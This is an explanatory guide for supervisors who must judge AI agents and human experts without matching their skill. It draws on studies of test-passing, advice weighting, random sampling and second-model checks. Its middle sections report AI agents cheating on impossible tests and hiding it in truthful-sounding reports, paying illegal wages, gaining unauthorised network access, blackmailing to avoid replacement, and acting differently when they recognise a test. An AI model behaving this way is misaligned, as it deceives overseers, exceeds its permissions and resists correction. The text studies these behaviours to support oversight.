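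Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, adapted these tasks to separate the effects of pressure from those of tool failure. They made the safe tool work at once, work after a retry, or fail permanently, and varied the pressure independently. They tested seven models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, in one scenario each from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, for a total of 21 combinations of model and scenario.

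When the safe tool failed permanently rather than temporarily, models used the risky tool more often in 18 of the 21 combinations and less often in none. In the cybersecurity scenario, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when retrying the safe one would work. When the safe tool had failed permanently, the model used the risky one in 42 of 102 runs, each time after seeing the failure.

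Pressure had no such consistent effect. Qi and colleagues tested eight kinds of pressure with both temporary and permanent failure, which gave 336 comparisons. Use of the risky tool rose in 50, fell in 58 and did not change in 228. Each comparison had at most six runs on either side, so the tests could have missed small effects. But if pressure had the strong general effect that the earlier figures seem to suggest, increases should have far outnumbered decreases.

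In other tasks in the same study, models filled in records from given facts. In one task, about album sales, the usual rule required the figure from the sales records, while an alternative rule required giving journalists a figure from the distribution ledger. Across five such tasks, alternative rules that made a false entry seem acceptable raised the average share of distorted records from 1.2% to 24.8%. By contrast, in a version of these tasks where the models used tools, adding a sentence about what they or their employer stood to gain slightly reduced distortion, from 36.7% to 32.5%.

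### Targets that nobody can meet honestly

A target can have the same effect as a broken tool if no permitted action can meet it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which a cost target became stricter every ten periods. In the last phase it fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320, and five of the eight models paid the illegal wage. In an otherwise identical run with a constant target, every model obeyed the law. In a trading task, violations likewise appeared only once no legal trade could meet the target.

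A manager who doesn't understand a trade can still notice that a target is stricter than anything anyone has achieved within the rules, or that a tool has failed ten times in a row. These are good moments to check an agent's work more closely.

Some kinds of pressure can make models more careful. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), models reviewed a company's accounts while the client asked for a lower estimate. None gave in to a statistically significant degree. When the researchers added a career incentive, most models referred the matter to someone else instead of changing their estimate. The result fits with Qi and colleagues' finding that an instruction can matter more than the stakes, since auditing has explicit professional rules about such requests. However, the pressure was mild and the study covered only one auditing task.

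### Cheating on impossible tasks

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested more recent commercial models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, a program had to recognise palindromes regardless of punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the models to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but they also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

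They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program that satisfied the wrong one. Each model attempted every task six times, with no pressure, repeated failure and criticism, or a threat of shutdown, and with or without a note that a human auditor would review all changes. Two AI judges then read the reports of the agents that had cheated:

| Model | Cheated, out of 120 attempts | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
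|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 of 120 |

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated equally often, but a supervisor would be better off with Kimi because it usually explained what it had done. Gemini never explained its cheating. In one task, where a faulty test expected a wrong answer, Gemini wrote a correct search program, added a line that returned the wrong answer for that test, and reported that all tests had passed. The report was true, so a supervisor who could not read the program would have had no reason to suspect cheating.

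Asking the models beforehand would not have revealed much. Ozer and Nti had also given each model 200 dilemmas with a choice between an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 and Kimi never chose the shortcut, and Gemini chose it twice, but all three then cheated on most of the programming tasks.

The effect of pressure was less clear. Ozer and Nti had planned to compare the first five models' unpressured attempts with their pressured attempts, combining both kinds of pressure. Pressure appeared to increase cheating, but the result was not significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses. In a later, unplanned step, they analysed only the three of these models that cheated at all. Those models cheated in 68% of attempts without pressure, 86% after repeated failure and criticism, and 67% under a threat of shutdown. This difference fits the evidence on broken tools, but they noticed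 it only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

The instructions were also ambiguous, since an agent could not satisfy both the specification and all five tests. Ozer and Nti tried telling agents that the specification took priority and that they should leave the bad test failing and report it. With this guidance, all seven models stopped cheating, in 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may have come from uncertainty about which instruction mattered more. The ambiguity does not excuse reports that failed to mention the conflict, because an agent could have explained the conflict whichever instruction it followed.

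Agents also break rules outside artificial tests like these. Ozer and Nti cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet. While looking for ways to improve their scores, the agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Calm words and desperate measures

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports experiments that cast doubt on whether a supervisor can notice trouble from an agent's tone, for instance when its messages become frantic after several failures. The researchers searched the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns linked to 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate".

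Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found these patterns by asking the model to write short stories in which a character felt a given emotion, then recording its internal activity as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion. They called this pattern an emotion vector. They stress that these vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

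The researchers tracked the "desperate" vector while the model tried to write a program that had to run impossibly fast. The vector's activity was low at the first attempt, rose after each failure and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. It fell once the shortcut had passed.

To find out whether the vector affected behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened it, which they call steering. On impossible programming tasks, strengthening the "desperate" vector led to more cheating, and strengthening the "calm" vector led to less. The researchers also tested fictional office scenarios in which the model learned that it would be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22% of these scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased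 this share, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it. The released version rarely used blackmail.

The model's tone did not reliably show whether it was cheating. When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and its text contained outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, cheating increased just as much, but in some cases the text remained composed and methodical, so a supervisor who read only the text would have seen nothing wrong.

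These results come from one model, and steering changes its internal activity in ways that ordinary use may not. They show that calm text can accompany cheating, but not how often it does. Without that figure, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a calm tone. Developers could make a calm tone even weaker evidence by training models to sound calm. Anthropic warns that such training may not remove the underlying patterns and could teach models to hide them.

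Developers can monitor this internal activity, and Anthropic suggests treating a rise in the "desperate" vector as a warning to check the model's output more closely. Most supervisors lack this access, but they can still see how many times an agent has tried and failed, which the vector tracked in the programming example.

### When the model recognises the test

Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes a good result weaker evidence.

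Suppose that 90% of reliable agents pass a pressure test, compared with 30% of unreliable ones. A pass is then three times as likely from a reliable agent as from an unreliable one. If unreliable agents recognise the test half of the time and always behave well when they do, 65% of them will pass, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. A failure is still stronger evidence, because it is 3.5 times as likely from an unreliable agent as from a reliable one, down from seven times. A supervisor should therefore take a failure seriously but not rely on a pass alone.

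Telling models about the checks has had uneven effects. In Qi and colleagues' record-keeping tasks, announcing the evaluation reduced the average share of distorted records from 32.4% to 25.4%, but most of the decreases were not consistent across repeated runs. In Ozer and Nti's study, the note about an auditor reduced Kimi's cheating from 57 of 60 attempts to 26 and GPT-5.6's from 97% to 75%, but made no clear difference to DeepSeek or Qwen. If a note like this improves an agent's conduct, the supervisor can keep it in the agent's everyday instructions, provided somebody does check.

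### How to run a pressure test

Suppose the owner of a travel agency uses an AI agent to book business trips. The agent must not spend more than a client's limit without approval, which the owner can check without knowing how to find a good fare. To see how the agent behaves under pressure, the owner prepares 50 ordinary requests in which a suitable trip fits the limit, and makes a second version of each with a limit that is too low. The agent handles both versions with and without a tight deadline, always in a simulated booking system that spends no money. The results might look like this invented example:

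| | A suitable trip fits the limit | No suitable trip fits the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Limit broken in 1 of 50 | Limit broken in 12 of 50 |
| Tight deadline | Limit broken in 1 of 50 | Limit broken in 14 of 50 |

The deadline made almost no difference, and chance could easily explain the change from 12 to 14. The agent broke the rule mainly when it could not complete the task without breaking it. If the owner had compared only the top left and bottom right cells, the deadline would have appeared to raise violations from 2% to 28%. The owner can tell the agent to stop and ask when nothing fits the limit, and can then rerun the same requests.

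It is hard to change one thing at a time, because realistic pressures tend to occur together. *EAIR* (2026) compared mild and strong pressure on groups of agents that paid compensation to customers. The strong condition changed the instructions, the consequences on a performance dashboard and the manager's warnings. The groups broke the rules in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. This difference could be due to chance, and if it is real, the comparison cannot show which change caused it. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents running a simulated coffee business were threatened with replacement and given a revenue target that no model had reached when working without a target. That test cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of the target.

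*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses a more careful design. In all 13 conditions, a user pushes for an answer with the same three messages. One condition uses only those messages, and the other 12 each add one sentence before them, such as a false claim that the model agreed earlier. Any consistent difference from the messages-only condition must therefore come from the added sentence.

The exact wording can matter as much as the kind of pressure. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared 12 ways of pressing small models on factual questions against one standard script. One model's answers collapsed at rates ranging from 22 percentage points below the standard script's rate to 8 points above it. The owner of the travel agency should therefore word the deadline in several ways and check that the results do not depend on one phrase.

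Each run of a stress test should start in a new conversation. Ozer and Nti asked models to choose between a small sum now and a larger one later, then applied pressure. The pressure shifted the models' choices towards the immediate sum much more when it followed an earlier answer in the same conversation than when the same words appeared in a new one. Ozer and Nti concluded that the effect had little to do with stress, because models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

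The pressure in a stress test must not give the agent permission to break the rule. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a manager demanded better results but never lifted a restriction, so any violation came from the agent. In the most forceful message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day". If the agent asked for clarification, it received one of five fixed replies that avoided the question, which kept the runs comparable. The test does not reward asking, but a supervisor should record it as good conduct.

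The owner should score each run by whether the agent booked within the limit, stopped and asked, broke the limit and said so, or broke it without saying so. The last outcome is the most serious because the owner might never discover it. Even if the agent never breaks the limit in 50 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 6%, so a rule that protects against serious harm needs many more runs or a control that the agent cannot override.

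Scoring an agent's language rather than its behaviour can mislead. *Under Pressure* (2026) tested a very small model 20 times with each of eight emotional framings, on tasks with both visible and hidden tests. The model used openly honest language in 7 of the runs with a calm framing and none of those with a pressured one. It used phrases that suggested a shortcut in 11 of the pressured runs and none of the calm ones. But its work passed all the hidden tests in 5 of the pressured runs and only 1 of the calm ones. A supervisor should worry about 3 other pressured runs, in which the model passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

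## Checking results and comparing experts

Supervisors can judge people and AI systems by their results or by other experts' opinions, which depend less on self-presentation than composure or stated confidence do. But a supervisor who cannot do the work still needs someone to establish what a good result is, and has to decide which expert to believe.

### Choosing between two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other. By a novice he meant someone who has no opinion on the subject, or too little confidence in their opinion to use it to judge the experts. In *Experts* (2001), he listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024),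 Levy objects to all five, mainly because using them well takes the expertise novices lack.

Novices usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or support the conclusion. Goldman thought they could still learn from how a debate goes, because an expert who can answer every objection probably knows more than one who cannot. He trusted quick, smooth replies less, because coaching can produce them. Levy objects that well-prepared debaters will look better than real experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too. This objection is even stronger for language models, which can produce a plausible reply to almost any criticism within seconds.

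Goldman used probability theory to show that agreement from other experts can be worthless as evidence. Suppose expert X believes a claim and a second expert, Y, agrees. As with a first officer who agrees with a captain, the likelihood ratio depends on how often Y would also agree if X were wrong. A disciple who believes everything X does will always agree, so the ratio is 1, and a thousand such disciples add nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y would have noticed some of X's mistakes, for instance by running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in X's reasons.

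Levy doubts that outsiders can judge whether experts defer to each other too much, because good experts also depend on other experts. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without being a specialist in it, and the right amount of deference differs from field to field. Unlike the general public, supervisors can arrange for independent opinions. A hospital manager, for example, can send a second radiologist the images without the first one's report.

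Appraisals include degrees, licences and professional ratings. Goldman treated them as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider basic. Levy objects that the novice then has to know which examiners to trust, and that in lasting disputes both sides have impressive credentials. Campaigners against climate science, for example, had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Credentials are more useful when there is no organized effort to confuse the novice, as when hiring an electrician.

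Novices can often find out about an expert's conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the difference may be because companies funded research on their more promising drugs. Levy notes that each side in a dispute can usually accuse the other of bias, since even honest scientists need grants and want prestige, and that a novice cannot tell whose judgement is more affected. A supervisor can sometimes remove a conflict of interest, for example by paying an inspector the same fee regardless of the findings.

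Goldman thought track records might be the best source of evidence about experts, because novices can sometimes check a claim later even if they could not judge it when the expert made it. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. Likewise, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that novices do not, especially when there were thousands of possible wrong answers. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for others.

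Levy replies with the example of a car mechanic. A driver whose new brake pads work well knows that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. The driver could ask how often friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but the friends may drive on different roads or brake less sharply. A fair comparison would require assigning a large group of drivers to mechanics at random.

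Levy concludes that the five sources only help people extend trust from experts they already trust to new ones. They give little help to people who don't know whom to trust or who trust the wrong experts. His argument is most persuasive for public disputes, such as the one over Covid lockdowns, in which experts disagree even about how to measure success. Supervisors in ordinary workplaces can keep records for years, get second opinions and decide who gets which case. But they still have to choose the first expert with little evidence, and a poor choice will affect every later comparison with that expert's answers.

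### How much weight people give a second opinion

Psychologists study the use of advice by asking someone, whom they call the judge, for a numerical estimate. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. The weight of the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, hears an adviser's guess of 1830 and settles on 1880. They have moved 25 of the 75 years towards the advice, which gives it a weight of one third, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

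In the first experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, with a small bonus for accuracy. They received advice from other students who were about as accurate. The participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, when the best weight would have been 0.44. Even so, their average error fell from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that adding the missing 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the error by only another one to three years. So when an adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised, getting a second opinion matters more than weighting it perfectly.

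People seem to have some sense of how little they know. Judges who knew less gave the advice an average weight of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for those who knew more. In a second experiment with 48 students, the better-informed judges gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate. The less informed judges gave even distant advice a weight of about half, and their average error fell from 64 years to 47.

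But they may still give too little weight to advice from a much better adviser. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high competence.

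Moving halfway is right only if both parties are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither party leans consistently in one direction, the best weight for the advice is

J² ÷ (J² + A²)

where J is the typical size of the judge's error and A that of the adviser's. If a manager's cost estimates are typically off by 10% and an engineer's by 5%, the best weight for the engineer's estimate is 100/125, or 0.8. The combined estimate would then typically be off by about 4.5%. With a weight of 0.48, it would be off by 5.7%, so the manager would have done better to adopt the engineer's figure unchanged. This is a trap for supervisors with a large skill gap, because compromising with the expert feels both modest and fair.

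People do not always defer to experts when they should. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports five studies of how people revise their beliefs about economic issues. Participants did not move further towards the opinions of expert economists than towards those of the general public. They favoured the experts more after the researchers made them feel they knew less. A supervisor might get a similar effect by trying to write an explanation of the subject before reading an expert's opinion.

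Judges also form opinions of advisers quickly. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) found that an adviser's reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A supervisor who remembers one bad mistake and forgets 50 good answers could drop the better of two advisers. Keeping a written count of each adviser's mistakes and good answers prevents this.

Several advisers who agree can also mislead a judge. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, people estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, saw three advisers' opinions and could then revise their own. The researchers varied whether they drew the three opinions independently. Participants were more accurate with independent opinions but more confident with dependent ones, which agreed more closely. Independent advisers often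 contradict each other, which makes them seem less reliable than they are.

### When good results mislead

Results can arrive too late to be useful, as in the research laboratories Ouchi describes. A structural engineer's mistake may not show until the first severe storm. By then the engineer may have retired, or the firm may have replaced the AI system that did the calculations.

Luck also affects results, especially when there are few of them. Suppose that, in the long run, complications follow 4% of one surgeon's operations and 8% of another's, although their patients are equally ill. If a manager compares 50 operations by each, there is about a 26% chance that the second surgeon will have no more complications than the first, in which case the manager would see no difference or prefer the worse surgeon.

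More data will not help if the surgeons treat different patients. In this invented example, Lena takes most of the difficult operations:

| Surgeon | Complications in difficult operations | Complications in routine operations | All complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 16 of 160 (10%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 17 of 200 (8.5%) |
| Mark | 6 of 40 (15%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

Lena has the lower rate for both kinds of operation but the higher rate overall. To compare the surgeons fairly, the manager needs someone other than the two of them to classify each operation as difficult or routine before anyone knows how it went. If the manager assigns patients by rota instead, both surgeons will get a similar mix over time. A rota like this made the comparison of younger and older hospitalists unusually convincing.

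People can also improve a measure without improving the work. When Medicare began to penalise readmissions, hospitals apparently achieved part of the fall in readmissions by selecting their patients. The risk is greatest when the people being supervised choose which results to report. A surgeon's ten best cases or an AI company's demonstration shows what is possible under favourable conditions. To learn the usual quality of the work, a supervisor should choose which cases to check, preferably at random and after the work is finished.

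### How developers check software agents

Software developers were among the first professionals to supervise AI agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience and could usually read what an agent wrote, so they were not clearly less skilled than their agents. The shortcuts the developers took when supervising agents are still relevant to less skilled supervisors, who have even more reason to take them.

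The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions it must not take, agreed on a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work. They reviewed the result afterwards, but this was slow because there was so much code, and after each correction they might have to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line. Others relied on four shortcuts.

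One developer said they checked only an agent's plan and final result, and did not care what it did in between. This works if the agent follows the plan, but another developer had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. A third estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, but sounded confident anyway. A supervisor can ask someone to compare a few finished jobs with their plans, which takes less time than reviewing every job in full.

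Developers also treated passing tests as proof of correct code, though several recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests. One thought that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. The tests would then have to cover everything that matters, including unusual inputs. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only about a quarter of the full set. If the agent writes both the program and the tests, a single misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

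The third shortcut was to skim the output, the list of changes or the agent's reasons. One developer checked that the work matched the agent's stated reasons. This can expose a contradiction, but it will miss a wrong idea if the work is consistent with it. Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that quick scans are especially risky for long and complex tasks.

The fourth shortcut comes closest to supervision across a skill gap. When developers worked with unfamiliar tools, they tended to trust the agent because they could not judge it. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding them all plausible. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar.

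The interviews do not show how often these shortcuts let mistakes through, and the developers mostly delegated small tasks. Several also treated an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble, one that takes no programming skill to notice, because agents then tended to drift from the task. One developer found that correcting an agent at that point did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

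### What 300 clean checks show

Supervisors who cannot review everything can have an expert check a random sample. Suppose that an AI system processes insurance claims and the manager has a qualified assessor check 300 random decisions. The assessor finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since the sample may have missed the errors. If it is p, the chance of 300 clean checks in a row is

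(1 − p)^300

At an error rate of 1%, this chance is 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a clean sample less than one time in 20, and statisticians would put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of checks:

| Random checks without an error | Upper limit for the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
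| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the assessor had found one error in the 300, the limit would be about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the assessor recognises every error. If the assessor notices only 60% of them, the limit for 300 clean checks rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If the checks are done by the manager, who cannot recognise errors at all, 300 clean checks give no information about the error rate. The sample must also be random. Checking only the claims that customers complained about would miss most overpayments, because few customers complain about being paid too much.

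The manager can learn little about rare disasters from even a good sample. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is so wrong that it costs the insurer a million dollars. 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding such an error, but an insurer that handles 50,000 claims a year can expect five of them. The manager would need about 30,000 clean checks to show that the rate was below one in 10,000.

A better approach is to check decisions more closely when a mistake would cost more. The manager can see how much money a claim involves, even without knowing how to assess it. If only 2% of claims are large enough for a disastrous mistake, the assessor can review all of those and a random sample of the rest. For mistakes that nobody can undo, the insurer may need a fixed limit, such as a system that cannot release a large payment without a second signature.

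The 300 checks also apply only to the system that made those decisions. If the supplier installed a new version after the first 250, only the last 50 are direct evidence about the current one, and the limit for 50 clean checks is 5.8%. A new model may have different training and make mistakes the old one never did, whereas a human assessor who takes a training course is still largely the same person. Changes to the system's instructions or tools can have a similar effect, so the manager should record the version and settings with every check.

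The manager can reuse the old checks by running the new version on the same 300 claims and asking the assessor to review only the decisions that changed. If 12 changed, 12 reviews will show whether the new version is better or worse on those claims. It could still fail on kinds of claims that the sample did not include, so the assessor should also check some new ones.

Supervisors may also assume that a record covers more than it does. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found in laboratory experiments that people tend to judge AI by what is difficult for humans, so they take success on a hard task as strong evidence of general ability and failure on an easy one as strong evidence against it. But the order of difficulty can be different for an AI system. A manager who has seen a system solve a difficult legal problem should still have someone check whether it copies dates correctly.

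### Asking a second model

A second AI model is much cheaper than a human expert, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Models from different companies learn from much of the same writing, and some learn from text that other models produced. Goldman's point about disciples applies here too. Suppose that the first model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that the second agrees with 90% of those correct answers. The value of its agreement then depends on how many of the first model's mistakes it repeats:

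| Mistakes the second model repeats | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Chance the answer is right if they agree | Chance the first model is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 98.8% | 50% |
| 30% | 3 | 96.4% | 56% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 93.1% | 69% |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |

If two models rarely share mistakes, their agreement reduces the chance of an error from 10% to just over 1%. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, the chance is still about 7%. The models would then agree on 87% of all questions, which could easily reassure a supervisor who did not know how many mistakes they shared.

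The rate of shared mistakes depends on the models and the task, so supervisors should measure it on their own work. The owner of the building firm already has an inspector's answers to 100 questions, 26 of which the AI system got wrong. The owner can put those 26 questions to a second model and count how often it gives the same wrong answer. If it does so 13 times, it repeats half of the first system's mistakes. The second model should see only the question, because a persuasive argument from the first system could mislead it.

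The second model can also be weaker than the one it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how this affects oversight. They had language models play four games in which one player tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent this. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

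1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the opponent wins 50% of the time. One rated 200 points lower at the game itself wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

General ability does not translate equally into skill at every game, so Engels and colleagues also rated the models' general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed when the overseer was 400 points behind in general ability:

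| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success rates fell further when the system being overseen was stronger. Debate did best because more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. However, a judge who chose between two debaters by tossing a coin would be right half the time, so debate's 51.7% success rate is too low to rely on. This result also depends on the assumption that the two sides really opposed each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

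The percentages take into account oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If four stages each have an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 66%.

In this research the overseer was the less capable party, unlike in most studies of human supervisors. But all the players were language models, and the games simplified real work. For instance, the hidden functions in the programs were often obvious to humans. The results are better evidence that oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows than they are evidence of how often a particular human supervisor would succeed.

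### Paying people to stay alert

People who check an AI system's work may pay less attention when it rarely makes mistakes. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or no AI.

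Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, identified an economic reason for this. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that as errors become rarer, organisations have to pay people more to keep looking for them. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a firm pays a checker a fee for each document that turns out to be correct, and that checking one takes effort worth $2 to the checker. If the AI system gets 5% of documents wrong, a checker who approves everything unread still earns the fee 95% of the time. Careful checking adds only the other 5%, so it is worthwhile only if

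5% × fee > $2

The fee must therefore be more than $40 per document. If the system improves and gets only one document in 1,000 wrong, the fee must be more than $2,000.

No firm would pay that, and Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. They also found that firms benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can concentrate on the weak ones. Supervising a system that makes the same number of mistakes unpredictably costs more.

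Firms can reduce the cost by planting mistakes. If an expert inserts a mistake into 5% of the documents and the firm pays a little over $40 for each one the checker finds, careful checking is worthwhile again, at an average cost of about $2 per document. The checker must not be able to tell planted mistakes from real ones, so the expert should copy the kinds of mistakes the system has made. The firm also has to remove every planted mistake before the documents go out. The supervisor can use the share of planted mistakes that the checker finds to estimate how many real ones are getting through.
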